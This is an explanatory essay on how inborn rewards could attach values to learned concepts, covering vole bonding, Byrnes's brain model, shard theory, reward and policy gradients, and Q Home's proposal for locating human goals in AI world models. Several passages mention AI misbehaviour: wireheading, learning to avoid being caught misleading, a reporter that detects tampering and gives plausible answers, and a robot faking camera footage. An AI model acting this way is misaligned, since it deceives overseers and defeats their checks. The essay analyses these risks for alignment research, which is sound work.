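Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting pairs. To test for a bond, researchers put a vole in the middle of three chambers, with its partner on one side and a stranger of the same sex as the partner on the other, and record how much time it spends with each over three hours. *Social experience and social cohabitation with mating promote spinogenesis* reports that a bond takes about 24 hours together to form, or six if the voles mate. The preference for the partner lasts through at least two weeks of separation and has weakened after four, according to *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*.

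Genes can specify how a vole's brain reacts to mating, touch and smell, and these reactions change how the vole later responds to the animal that was there at the time, even though genes can't specify which animal that will be. The hormone vasopressin seems to be involved, since males that received it directly into the brain came to prefer a female after a short stay together without mating. *Neural Processing of Facial Attractiveness and Romantic Love* describes a study of male prairie voles in which activating one type of dopamine receptor helped a bond to form and activating a second type prevented it. The second type had become more common after two weeks with a female, though not after one day, which might help to keep a bonded male from bonding again.

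For a long time the hormone oxytocin seemed essential to pair bonding. Drugs that block its receptor disrupt the preference for a partner, and the voles' promiscuous relatives have much less oxytocin binding in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. But voles that lack the receptor still form bonds, though more slowly. Long, Hoglen and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, recorded activity in the nucleus accumbens of 8 normal females and 9 without the receptor. In both groups, sniffing the male partner's face or flank produced more activity at a reunion on the fourth day than at their first meeting.

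The male hadn't changed, so the females' brains must have. They had attached a new response to one individual whom no gene describes, and they did it without a part that researchers had considered crucial. This gives some support to the claim that such attachments don't need a very delicate mechanism, but nobody yet knows which parts of the mechanism produce them, which makes it harder to copy.

In both species, the genes rely on timing rather than specifying where in the brain the mother or the partner will be represented. They cause a change at a time when the right individual is usually present, and the change affects whatever the brain is representing at that moment.

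### Byrnes's two-part brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has tried to explain how the same approach could work for much more abstract concepts. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and starts out random. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genes and provides rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. In an example from *Two subsystems*, a chapter of his earlier series, a squirrel's cortex learns squirrel behavior partly because its brainstem rewards it for burying nuts.

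Byrnes calls Turner's puzzle the *symbol grounding problem*. The learned world model is a vast set of unlabeled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", and some of these entries have to trigger the right inborn reactions. A fear of spiders illustrates his account of how that happens.

1. An inborn detector in the brainstem responds to small skittering shapes and causes alarm. It makes mistakes, reacting to centipedes and missing spiders that sit still.
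2. A *short-term predictor*, probably in or near the amygdala, receives signals from the world model and learns to predict the alarm. Whenever the detector fires, the predictor strengthens its connections from whichever concepts are active.
3. The detector also forces the person's attention onto the spider. Otherwise someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared would learn to be afraid of Taylor Swift.

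In the simplest version of such learning, the connection from an active concept changes by *η* × (*s* − *p*), where *s* is the detector's signal, *p* is the prediction and *η* sets the speed of learning. Suppose, for illustration, that *η* is 0.5 and the connection from "spider" starts at 0. The first spider gives *s* = 1 and *p* = 0, so the connection rises to 0.5. The second raises it to 0.75. If a friend then says that there is a spider behind you, the detector gives no signal, but the concept is active, so the predictor gives 0.75, which can be enough to set off the alarm. The lack of a signal doesn't weaken the connection, because in Byrnes's account this predictor learns only while you are paying attention to what you see.

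In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes applies the idea to goslings. He suggests that a crude detector for mother-like objects trains a "mommy" predictor between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then the training stops permanently. A permanent stop seems too rigid, at least for chicks, since those imprinted on a green ball can switch to a blue one. Byrnes says he hasn't read the imprinting literature closely and offers the sketch as practice.

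The longer account of social instincts extends the same steps to people. Inborn detectors for human faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that roughly means "thinking of a person". Predictors learn to switch it on even when nobody is there. The signal briefly draws attention away from one's own body, so any feeling the cortex represents then is probably the other person's. The steering subsystem can react to that feeling with compassion or, if the other person is an enemy, with glee. Byrnes is very confident about the detectors and predictors and fairly confident about the role of attention, but he calls his accounts of particular instincts speculative and oversimplified at best.

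Counts of cell types give the division some support. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, point out that maps of the whole mouse brain show the greatest variety of neurons in deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem. The cortex has far more neurons but mostly repeats the same types. This is expected if the cortex runs a general learning method at large scale and the deep regions contain hundreds of special-purpose circuits. But it doesn't show that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, or that any of the circuits work as Byrnes describes.

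Byrnes's account is hard to place among Turner's three possibilities. No gene specifies where the brain will store the concept "spider", but genes still connect alarm to the learned concept indirectly, by building something that trains the connection. If AI designers can build such a trainer too, the first possibility looks more likely than either side thought.

But the predictor learns to predict the detector, which is sometimes wrong about spiders. A learner with a good enough world model might work out which moving blobs set off its own brainstem, and connect its alarm to those rather than to spiders. The same worry arises with the vault's cameras. Most people who fear spiders seem to fear the animals themselves, but the three steps don't guarantee this.

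### Heritable values

In October 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that Turner and Pope had started from a mistaken view of genes. By then they were developing shard theory, an account of how rewards shape values, which assumed that most of the brain's circuits learn from scratch. Miller called this close to a "blank slate" view. He thought the argument from inaccessibility proved too much, since genes have no access to a finished spine either and still build one.

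Pope answered that the argument was about how an inborn circuit can connect to concepts that each person learns separately, not whether genes can build complicated things. A spine grows in the same place in everybody, so other parts of the body can attach to it without a mechanism for locating it.

Miller's main evidence was that values are heritable. A 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits, from studies of more than 14 million twin pairs, put average heritability at 0.49. Miller put the heritability of political values at about 40%, and reported that religious and moral values are heritable too. People's genes usually seem to matter much more than the families they grow up in. Heritability also often rises with age, but Miller thought it should fall if genes only set up a few rewards at birth and experience did the rest.

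Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. In the simplest twin studies, researchers estimate it by doubling the difference between the trait's correlations in identical and fraternal twins. For instance, correlations of 0.6 and 0.4 would give a heritability of 2 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 40%.

Heritability doesn't measure whether genes directly code for a trait. Byrnes gives two examples in *Heritability*. Genes build arms, but the number of arms a person has isn't very heritable, because most people with fewer than two have had an accident. Divorce is heritable, although no gene can contain anything about marriage law. He also quotes an old thought experiment about a society that starves and bullies red-haired children. In that society, genes for red hair would correlate with low test scores and so look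 like genes for intelligence. Turkheimer (2024) says in *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?* that the word wrongly suggests that our genes somehow program our behaviour. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, go further and say that we can't learn anything from heritability about what causes a trait.

Pope accepted the figures, and roughly guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in people's values. Byrnes expected heritability to rise with age. For example, suppose Alice's inborn rewards would make her sympathetic to authoritarian politics, but she grows up without hearing any arguments for it. She won't be an authoritarian child, but as an adult she will probably come across the arguments, and they will appeal to her more than to someone with different rewards.

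*Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* reports that chicks of three breeds all preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled version of it for the first five minutes, after which the breeds began to differ. Such a difference in preference could lead breeds to imprint on different things, and that difference would be heritable even though no gene refers to a particular hen.

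So heritable values are compatible with information inaccessibility. Miller's objection is stronger against the idea that the inborn part is simple. Turner and Pope had called the brain's reward circuitry crude, a word that Byrnes, who mostly sides with them, said he wouldn't have used. He guessed that describing the inborn rewards in something like code would take thousands of lines, compared with millions or billions for everything an adult likes and wants. Thousands of lines would be much easier to copy than a whole adult's values, but so far nobody has been able to write them down.

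## How reward could attach values to objects in a learned world model

A child can come to love the family dog even though no inborn reward is specific to that dog. In September 2022, Pope and Turner published *shard theory*, an account of how inborn rewards could lead to such love. In this theory, a shard is a learned influence on decisions, strengthened by past reward and active in certain situations. A person has many shards, which often conflict. On a wet morning, one might favour staying in bed and another walking the dog.

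Shard theory assumes that the cortex builds its world model by constantly predicting what the senses will register next. It also assumes that simple inborn circuits release rewards, which strengthen the thoughts and decisions that led to them. Researchers call this strengthening *credit assignment*, because only some thoughts get the credit for a reward. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens whatever led to the smile, such as telling a joke or deciding to see the friend at all. After enough smiles, the person has something like a friendship shard.

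### From a lick to a note on the fridge

On a rough version of this account, when a one-year-old reaches for a dog and it licks her hand, its warmth and fur set off a few inborn reward circuits. She has no concept of a dog yet, so the reward strengthens something closer to a tendency to reach for soft things that move.

The child's world model keeps improving, with or without rewards. The clicking of claws in the hall, the brown shape behind the sofa and the smell on the blanket all come from the dog. A model that includes the dog predicts them better than one that treats them separately, so she forms a concept of the dog. This concept is active before nearly every lick and cuddle, while any particular sight or sound comes before only some of them. Later rewards therefore strengthen decisions that depend on the concept, and by the age of three she goes looking for the dog even when nothing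 in the room has reminded her of it.

Planning extends this, because shards can respond to imagined futures as well as to present surroundings. At eight, the child is about to leave for a week at camp. She imagines nobody giving the dog its pills while she is away, so she leaves a note on the fridge. She will be a hundred miles away when the dog takes the pills, so it can't reward her with a lick.

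A dog's licks reward a child for approaching it, but a child who had learned only from licks might want the dog near her without minding whether it was miserable. To want it to be well, she probably needs some reward for its seeming happy, like the rewards in Byrnes's account of social instincts. One critic told Pope that dogs are a convincing example only because human reward circuits already contain compassion. Pope answered that circuits cannot contain compassion and can only reward actions that probably came from it, and that this crude method evidently works. But even on Pope's view, the circuits must respond to some sign of another creature's happiness, not just to pleasant touch.

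### What a reward does to a learner

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that a learner need not be trying to get reward, though the word "reward" suggests that it is, and proposes the term "cognition-updater" instead. Turner later specified that the essay is about policy gradient methods, a family that includes PPO.

A *policy* gives the probability π(*a* | *s*) that the learner takes action *a* in situation *s*. The probability depends on a set of adjustable numbers, θ, such as the strengths of the connections in a network. After each action, the simplest policy gradient method, REINFORCE, changes them as follows:

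θnew = θold + α × *r* × ∇log π(*a* | *s*)

Here *r* is the reward, α is a fixed step size, and ∇log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to move the numbers to make the action just taken more likely.

The formula is a way to increase the average reward. In a single situation, the average is the sum of π(*a*) × *r*(*a*) over all actions, and its gradient is the sum of *r*(*a*) × ∇π(*a*). By a standard rule of calculus, ∇π(*a*) equals π(*a*) × ∇log π(*a*), so the gradient is also the sum of π(*a*) × *r*(*a*) × ∇log π(*a*), which is the average of *r* × ∇log π(*a*) over the actions the learner takes. A learner that makes this small change after every action will therefore move, on average, towards more reward.

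But the learner doesn't need to represent *r* anywhere. The situation and the action determine which connections change, and the reward determines only how much they change and, if rewards can be negative, in which direction. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the step size α, so this update rule gives us no more reason to think that the network wants reward than that it wants a larger step size.

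Suppose a child who meets a dog approaches it with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*w*)), where *w* is the strength of the connection from "dog" to approaching. The gradient after an approach is then 1 − *p*. If α is 1 and every approach brings a reward of 1, the first few approaches have these effects.

| Approach | *w* beforehand | Probability of approaching, *p* | Increase in *w* |
|---|---|---|---|
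| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 62% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 71% | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 76% | 0.24 |

If she stays away, *r* is 0 and *w* stays the same. After three rewarded approaches, she goes up to the dog about 75% of the time. The calculation doesn't require her to think about reward.

Turner uses this to explain why a trained agent needn't wirehead. In his example, a person presses a button to reward an AI whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, and the reward strengthens the AI's thoughts about rubbish. If the AI then learns what the button does, it has no existing motive to press it. It even has a reason not to, since rewarding itself for pressing buttons would soon make it stop caring about rubbish. Turner thinks people who care about dogs avoid wireheading for much the same reason.

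Reward can also strengthen a desire for reward. Someone who eats pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding" will have more thoughts like that in future. Turner accepts that many people care somewhat about reward, but expects it to be a secondary motive for most of them.

### The dog, its look and the feeling it gives

Turner also considers the objection that training selects agents for getting reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the same training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. This answers the objection, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants the agent to care about one thing in particular.

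When a child plays with her dog, at least three concepts are usually active: the dog, the look of the dog and the nice feeling it gives her. Suppose each has its own connection to approaching, and *w* is now the sum of the three. The first rewarded approach adds 0.5 to each connection and the second adds 0.18. After a thousand approaches, the three connections will still be equal. Reward has made her approach the dog, but it hasn't determined which of the three she values.

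Some experiences separate the dog from its look. A dog in a film can be seen but can't lick anyone, and a dog in a dark bedroom can lick someone who can't see it. Suppose a learner predicts rewards and corrects its errors, as in Byrnes's account of how people learn to fear spiders. Suppose also that "dog" and "look" each contribute 0.5 to the predicted reward, for a correct total of 1. During the film only "look" is active, so the learner predicts 0.5, but no reward comes. If the learner changes each active value by half the error, "look" falls to 0.25. At the next real meeting the two together predict only 0.75, so each rises by 0.125, to 0.625 for "dog" and 0.375 for "look". If films and real meetings keep alternating, "dog" approaches 1 and "look" approaches 0.

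The feeling is much harder to separate from the dog, and more experience makes the learner less likely to value the dog itself. When the child is ill and the dog gives her no pleasure, there is no reward, so she learns to predict less reward from "dog". When a kitten gives her the same feeling, she gets the reward without the dog. Reward tracks the feeling in both cases, so a learner that corrected all its errors would end up valuing the feeling.

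Byrnes describes a general form of this problem in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). Continued learning pulls a learner's desires towards whatever its reward circuits actually respond to, including their mistakes. Wireheading is a special case. Byrnes thinks stopping all such learning after a set time would be too crude, because a learner may pick up the wrong desire from its first reward. More selective limits might help, but the desires could then depend on which experiences happened to come first, and they might apply strangely to new situations. Byrnes offers no solution to this dilemma.

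### What might favour the dog

Timing may help attach value to the dog rather than the feeling, because the dog comes across the room just before the reward, while the feeling arrives with it. Byrnes argues in *Reward button alignment* (2025) that credit goes most easily to a noticeable event in the world that reliably and immediately precedes reward. He expects that an AI with a humanlike brain design could learn to want somebody to press a reward button after seeing only a few presses. More abstract targets, such as a desire to be helpful, would be much harder. A dog is quite noticeable, but a child can also look forward to a feeling, and then the thought of that feeling precedes the reward too.

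People don't always come to value things that precede a reward. *Self dialogue do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs* gives the example of a machine that gives you cookies whenever some random thing happens, such as a wispy cloud passing overhead. You want the cookies but don't start to love wispy clouds, and if you could easily open the machine and take the cookies, you would forget about the clouds. Perhaps the child likewise cares about the dog only because it comes before a reward.

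One difference is that you liked cookies before you ever saw the machine. In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise came before an electric shock, then sounded the noise and switched on a light together before each shock. The rats showed little fear of the light on its own, though rats that had only ever met the two together did fear it. Kamin called this *blocking*. The usual explanation is that the noise already predicted the shock, so there was no error left for the light to correct. (Blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest. In 2016 Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments that failed to reproduce it.)

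Cookies already predict the pleasure of eating cookies, so the cloud adds nothing to the prediction. A toddler may have no earlier concept that predicts the pleasure of being with the dog, so the dog can get the credit. Blocking therefore favours whichever concept comes first. If small children think about dogs before they think about their own feelings, this probably favours the dog over the feeling. But it also favours the dog's appearance over the dog itself, because she could recognise a brown furry shape before she understood what it was. She would then need surprises to correct the mistake, such as seeing the dog in a film or being with it in a dark bedroom.

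Reward may also attach value to the wrong concept first. Byrnes expects a learner to pick up "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because people who catch you get annoyed at once. By the same reasoning, a child who enjoys making her dog happy may first value its wagging tail.

Another possible tie-breaker is usefulness in planning. The child can learn almost nothing from the dog's appearance about what to do if it stops eating, whereas her concept of the dog connects to food, illness and the vet. She will therefore use the concept in many successful plans, and each success strengthens it. The weakness of this argument is that people also constantly use buses in their plans without loving them.

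But means sometimes become ends, and Byrnes doubts that the brain makes any deep distinction between the two. When he first had a smartphone, he took it out of his pocket to check Twitter, and after a while he was taking it out without knowing why. A child might similarly start by seeking out the dog for its licks and end up wanting the dog itself, although reaching for a phone without a reason is a poor model of love.

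Byrnes suggests extending the pause in learning from his spider example. He thinks a person's model of what is good and bad for others changes only when other people are physically present, though it influences decisions at other times too. That would explain why we don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even though nobody is there to look hurt. A similar rule could preserve the dog's value for the child at camp. Under the plain error-correcting rule, each unrewarded thought about the dog would weaken that value, so a prediction of 1 would fall to 0.5 after one thought and to 0.25 after two. If the value could change only when the dog was present, a week of such thoughts would leave it intact.

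Once the child values the dog, she has a reason to keep her beliefs about it accurate. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes imagines a supervillain who threatens to blow up the moon. Somebody who loves the moon wouldn't respond to the threat by making themselves believe that "the moon" is a paper circle taped to the ceiling, because they would judge that plan by their present values. This explains why a value might stay attached to the moon, but not how it became attached. The same dialogue raises the question of how a designer who found a pattern of activity for "human flourishing" in an AI could be sure that it wasn't the pattern for somebody saying those words.

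### Acting for an outcome and acting from habit

The child in the numerical example has learned only a habit, a connection from "dog" to approaching that includes nothing about what happens next. If the dog began to bite, she would at first approach it just as often. To leave a note on the fridge, she would have to represent an outcome and act to bring it about.

Psychologists can tell the two apart in animals by making an outcome less attractive after the animal has learned how to get it. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the classic procedure, called *outcome devaluation*. Rats learn to press a lever for food. The experimenters then put half of them off that food by letting them eat their fill or making them associate it with sickness. The rats can then press the lever again, but no food comes, so they can't learn anything new about what pressing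 brings. After moderate training, the rats that no longer want the food press less. After extensive training, they press about as much as the others.

A version with two levers compares each rat with itself. In *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* (2024), one lever had produced food pellets and the other sugar water. The rats had an hour of free access to one of these, then ten minutes with both levers and no rewards. Each rat's score was its presses on the lever for the other reward, minus its presses on the lever for the one it had just filled up on, divided by its total presses. A rat that pressed 30 times for the reward it still wanted and 10 times for the other would score (30 − 10)/40, or 0.5. A rat acting purely from habit would score about 0.

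Mice also take account of the outcome after limited training. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), which used two flavours of a nutritional drink, mice pressed less when they had just had 45 minutes' access to the flavour they had been working for. Habits seem to depend partly on separate brain mechanisms. In *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* (2025), rats with inflammation in part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, kept acting for the outcome even after training on a schedule that reliably produces habits.

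People make few mistakes of this kind in the laboratory. In *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain* (2025), participants responded on about 10% of trials for outcomes that had lost their value, compared with an error rate of about 7% when the outcome was still valuable. According to Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, researchers may also mistake deliberate actions for habits, because weak devaluation procedures can leave people still wanting the outcome.

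So animals can attach value to an outcome that they represent. The child at camp needs to do this, and the simple policy gradient example doesn't explain it. In 1991 Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson found that rats that had fallen ill after eating a food kept working for it until they had tasted it again. The value stored with the food apparently didn't change until that second taste, which fits Byrnes's remark that people get addicted to drugs by trying them, not by hearing about them.

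However, these experiments don't show that a rat values food for its own sake. A rat that has just eaten its fill stops working for pellets, even though the pellets haven't changed. The rat seems to want what the food does for it. A comparable test for the child would be an allergy that made the dog's company unpleasant. If she valued the dog as a rat values pellets, she would stop caring whether it was well.

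Turner's favourite example, pizza, raises the same problem. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. But credit assignment should strengthen thoughts about pizza in the same way as thoughts about a dog. If it makes pizza a mere source of pleasure but the dog an object of love, shard theory needs to explain why. Rewards for the dog's apparent happiness might explain the difference, since a pizza has no happiness to respond to.

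### Do people really learn this way?

*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a more general objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argues that many kinds of reinforcement learning produce agents that aim at reward. For example, an agent might learn to predict reward and then search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. AIXI works somewhat like this, and Turner agrees that it aims at reward. People also make plans, so the policy gradient formula can't establish what they want.

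In Byrnes's intermediate view, people search for good plans but judge them by the values they have learned so far, which may differ from the rewards they would actually get. Smoking might be very rewarding, but Byrnes has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. A critic instead took people's reluctance to try cocaine as a sign that evolution had built in our attachment to the real world, and that an agent relying only on its own rewards would be drawn to wireheading. Both accounts predict that people will avoid cocaine, so this behavior isn't evidence for one over the other.

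Turner has since withdrawn one of the arguments from 2022, that a learner will acquire other values before it knows what reward is. This still seems right for children, who value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers it more likely that an AI will seek reward for its own sake, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one that does so reliably.

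The alignment researcher Fabien Roger questioned whether shards add anything to the theory. He compared it to AlphaGo, a Go-playing system in which one part learns which moves to make and another, the value function, learns to estimate who is winning. Shard theory appears to replace the value function with a collection of shards, and Roger doubted that this predicts anything beyond "the value function is a neural network". Turner's example of a successful prediction is that we care more about people we can see, because we mostly learned to care in other people's presence. An ordinary neural network with the same experiences might well show the same tendency.

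Shard theory also has trouble explaining why people value things they have never encountered. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, finds that the theory resembles what psychologists know about conditioning but leaves out "top-down" influences on what people come to value. Another critic thinks people learn most of their values through language and culture, and that inborn drives only provide the starting point. Someone who has never been near a whale may still give money to protect whales, even though no whale has ever preceded a reward for them. Their love of dogs might have spread to other animals. Or their parents might have praised them for being kind to animals, but the earlier ambiguity would remain, because caring about whales and appearing to care would have earned the same praise.

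## Whether limits on understanding make human goals easy to locate

If shard theory is right, a child comes to love her dog as she learns about it, without anyone having to look inside her head to arrange this. But a designer who wants an AI to protect a diamond may have to search a world model full of unlabeled entries for the one that represents the diamond. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home (2025), who writes on the forum LessWrong, proposes a way to shorten that search. Q Home argues that people can care only about things whose behaviour they could follow or influence. If so, the objects of human values must behave fairly simply, whatever physics turns out to be, and a search could skip everything that doesn't.

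### What people could follow or influence

Q Home argues that if something was too hard for people to understand or affect in the past, they couldn't have pursued it, so it couldn't have become one of their values. On this view, new values grow out of old ones, as when people enjoy subtle pleasures because these resemble simpler ones. Anything complicated that people care about today should therefore be connected to something easier to understand or affect. Q Home accepts that other kinds of mind might not work like this, but thinks humans must, however wrong their beliefs about the world are.

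The limits on people's understanding depend on what they could understand, even if they never have. Someone who has never heard of the red-lipped batfish could still easily understand how one usually behaves.

Q Home turns this into a method by starting with what the senses register. A green ball is easier to follow if it moves slowly and continuously, doesn't swerve and has few separate parts. A program could check every other quantity in a world model for similar properties, including quantities that no sensor registers directly. It could then sort them into classes, with the easiest in V1, slightly harder ones in V2, and so on up to V*n*.

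Ease of control works similarly. Some actions are simpler than others, and a quantity is easy to control if it changes along with a simple action, as the ball's position does when somebody pushes it. Q Home calls this definition incomplete and admits that combining several properties into one ordering involves arbitrary choices.

The search then goes in stages.

1. Look for a world model that consists only of V1 quantities.
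2. Look for one that consists of V2 quantities and predicts better.
3. Continue up to V*n*, and treat whatever is left as noise. The AI has to predict the noise, in case it adds up to a catastrophe, but no human goal concerns its internal workings.

An early model might represent a diamond as a solid object without parts, and a later one might represent it as a cloud of atoms. Each model should differ only slightly from the one before, so a program could track the diamond from one to the next. The carbon-counting AI jumped from indivisible atoms to protons and neutrons, and had no rule for connecting the two.

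Q Home's argument relies only on human limits, so it doesn't require very different minds to converge on the same concepts, as some researchers hope they will. It does require a scale of simplicity that people and the AI share. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, objected that there may not be one, and that an AI could do something simple in its own internal language but complicated in ours. Q Home replied that there are many scales, and that designers could pick any that starts with properties people definitely find easy. This works only if the designers also control how the AI forms its concepts. Q Home assumes that they do, and that the AI thinks in a special language that lets them measure each concept's complexity.

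### Diamonds, pictures and extra lives

Q Home applies the ordering to five things that a goal about diamonds might refer to.

| Candidate | How easy it is to follow or control | How likely people are to care about it |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud of atoms we call a diamond | Easy | Most likely |
| Images of the diamond | Easy | Most likely |
| Single atoms in the diamond | Hard, because they are so small | Less likely |
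| Single photons bouncing off it | Fairly simple, but much too fast | Even less likely |
| Quantum entanglements between its atoms and other objects | Hardest, because nothing in everyday life works like this | Least likely |

The ordering is more useful for ruling things out than for predicting what people will love. By Q Home's comparisons, a train is in some ways easier to understand than a dog, since it has no brain and stays on its track, but this doesn't imply that a child will love the train more.

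The ordering rules out three of the five candidates, but it ranks images as high as diamonds, and a designer most needs to tell those two apart. Yudkowsky (2016) uses strawberries to describe the difference in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. An AI that learns the word "strawberry" from a teacher's webcam pictures might take it to mean the pixels rather than their cause. Both meanings are easy to follow, so the AI can't use the ordering to work out which one the teacher meant.

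The same gap appears in Q Home's comparison with a memory scanner, a tool for cheating at video games. A player who wants unlimited lives doesn't know where the game stores the number of lives. So the player lists every value in the game's memory, loses a life, and discards the values that haven't gone down. After gaining a life, the player discards those that haven't gone up, and after a period with no change in lives, those that have changed. If each round removed 99% of the irrelevant values, three rounds would reduce a million of them to one. The player wouldn't have to read the game's code, just as a designer would like to find diamonds without decoding the whole world model.

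But the scan often leaves at least two values, the real number of lives and the number on the screen. They go up and down together, so more rounds of the same kind won't separate them.

The player can tell them apart by changing one to 99 and continuing to play. If that one was only the displayed number, the game will still end when the real lives run out. A designer might try something similar with a world model. Changing the diamond in the model should change the predicted picture, but not the other way around.

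This test goes beyond Q Home's ordering and has its own problems. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, on a contest about the diamond in the vault, discusses a proposal to change a predictor's internal state and see how a reporting system's answers change. The reporting system might learn to detect when the predictor has been altered and give whatever answers a person would find plausible.

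Q Home suggests that people care about real strawberries because the concept of a real strawberry resembles the concept of sensory information about strawberries. This may explain how someone who values the look of a strawberry could come to value the fruit, but not why they would then refuse a convincing picture.

### Animals seen through a camera

Q Home had tried to close this gap in an earlier post, *Half-baked idea*, from February 2025. An AI watches a room full of animals through a camera, and its designers want it to care about the animals rather than their images. They describe the moving shapes in the video by their sizes, relative speeds and continuous movement, and have the AI look for the best world model containing objects like that. The AI might settle on a model of the camera's screen, where patches of pixels have all these properties. So Q Home adds a rule that the AI should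 prefer the model with the most such objects. The world contains many such objects that never appear on camera, so the AI should choose a model of the world over a model of the screen.

Suppose there are five animals in the room and three are in view on the screen. A model of the screen contains three suitable objects, while a model of the room and the screen contains eight, the five animals and the three images. The counting rule selects the larger model, but that model still includes the images, so someone has to tell the AI which of the eight objects its goal is about. Q Home replies in the comments that the model would be readable enough for designers to pick out the real things directly. The counting rule would then give designers a model in which they could find the animals, which AIXI's designers did not have, but they would still have to make the final choice themselves.

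The rule also needs to limit how complicated a model can be. Otherwise, the AI could raise the count by adding any number of imaginary animals. Q Home hasn't found the right limit, but suggests counting only objects that contribute to a particular situation.

A commenter worried that the chosen properties might also fit cells or atoms, and doubted that an AI could sort this out very well without communicating with people. An imaginary video game in Q Home's post suggests a partial reply. Everything in the game is made of small balls, some of which swap places unpredictably whenever the player moves. The player can push a box to a chosen spot but can't control individual balls, so an AI that looked for what is easy to control should pick the box.

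The later post also tries to stop an AI from cheating with images. A robot has to pile up stones while cameras record it. It could hack the cameras and fake the video, but this would mean manipulating things much harder to follow than stones, so Q Home would restrict the robot to manipulating easier things. That might prevent hacking, but the robot could still hold a photograph of a pile of stones in front of the lens, because a photograph is about as easy to handle as a stone.

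Steiner pointed out that how easy something is also depends on the available technology. Q Home would let an AI turn cars pink with paint but not by arranging water droplets to create an illusion. Making paint takes a sophisticated industry, though, and an AI that started with no technology might find it easier to manipulate people than to rebuild that industry. Q Home answered that designers could limit the AI's resources separately, and could allow complicated manufacturing if the AI kept its effects away from people.

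### Friends whom nobody fully understands

A commenter called TsviBT thought the principle was false and offered friendship as a counterexample. You never fully understand a friend's mind, and part of the point of friendship is that your friend can always surprise you.

Q Home replied that in such cases people care about understandable properties of something they don't understand, and compared this to a program that generates random-looking numbers. You might have to understand how the program works to make it produce a particular number, but you can want it to keep working as it does now without understanding it at all. In the same way, you can want your friend to stay alive and remain the same person without being able to predict what he will say next.

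This is a good reply, but wanting a program to keep working as it does now requires knowing which program you mean, and the ordering doesn't help with that. An exact copy of your friend would be just as easy or hard to understand as he is. The children who refused copies of their blankets were choosing between things that behaved identically, and the best evidence that people value external objects concerns particular things like these. The difference between an original and a copy wouldn't matter to a diamond maximizer, but it would matter to someone guarding a family diamond, because a thief could replace it with one from a laboratory.

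TsviBT wasn't satisfied either, and thought Q Home was describing only how people pursue their values in the short term. TsviBT argued that an AI capable of killing everyone would have to think in truly new ways, so human values would need to hold even when translated into concepts no human has yet. Q Home thought this was too demanding a notion of "value". The proposal is for an AI that carries out limited tasks without killing or brainwashing anyone, so it doesn't have to learn everything people care about.

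TsviBT also objected that getting an AI to think in the special language, while keeping it useful, is almost the whole alignment problem again. Q Home more or less agreed, but said the principle also explains what the language should be based on, and described how the method would protect a diamond. A simple AI treats the diamond as a basic object, while a more complex AI models clouds of atoms. The principle would let a program find the cloud that corresponds to the simple AI's diamond, so designers could tell which of the complex AI's plans would preserve it. But finding that cloud is ontology identification, and the principle doesn't yet provide a procedure for it.

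### Food, taste and a caveman's spear

David Manheim, another commenter, objected that people have always wanted delicious food without understanding its chemistry or how the brain responds to it. They tried things, kept what they liked, and over thousands of years became much better at cooking.

Q Home agreed that taste depends on brain machinery that nobody can inspect, but distinguished three things a person might care about. The first is how food tastes. The second is which chemicals produce which tastes, and caring about that could require knowing some chemistry. The third, which anyone can want, is that food keeps tasting the way it does, whatever the explanation.

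Manheim also argued that we learn little about the cases we can't reach by judging the ones we can. Suppose somebody rates tea with one, two and three spoonfuls of sugar at 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. A straight line through these ratings gives 22 for ten spoonfuls, but most people wouldn't drink that tea. Manheim thinks that simple extrapolation of human values gets worse the further we go from familiar cases, and that this is a central problem for alignment.

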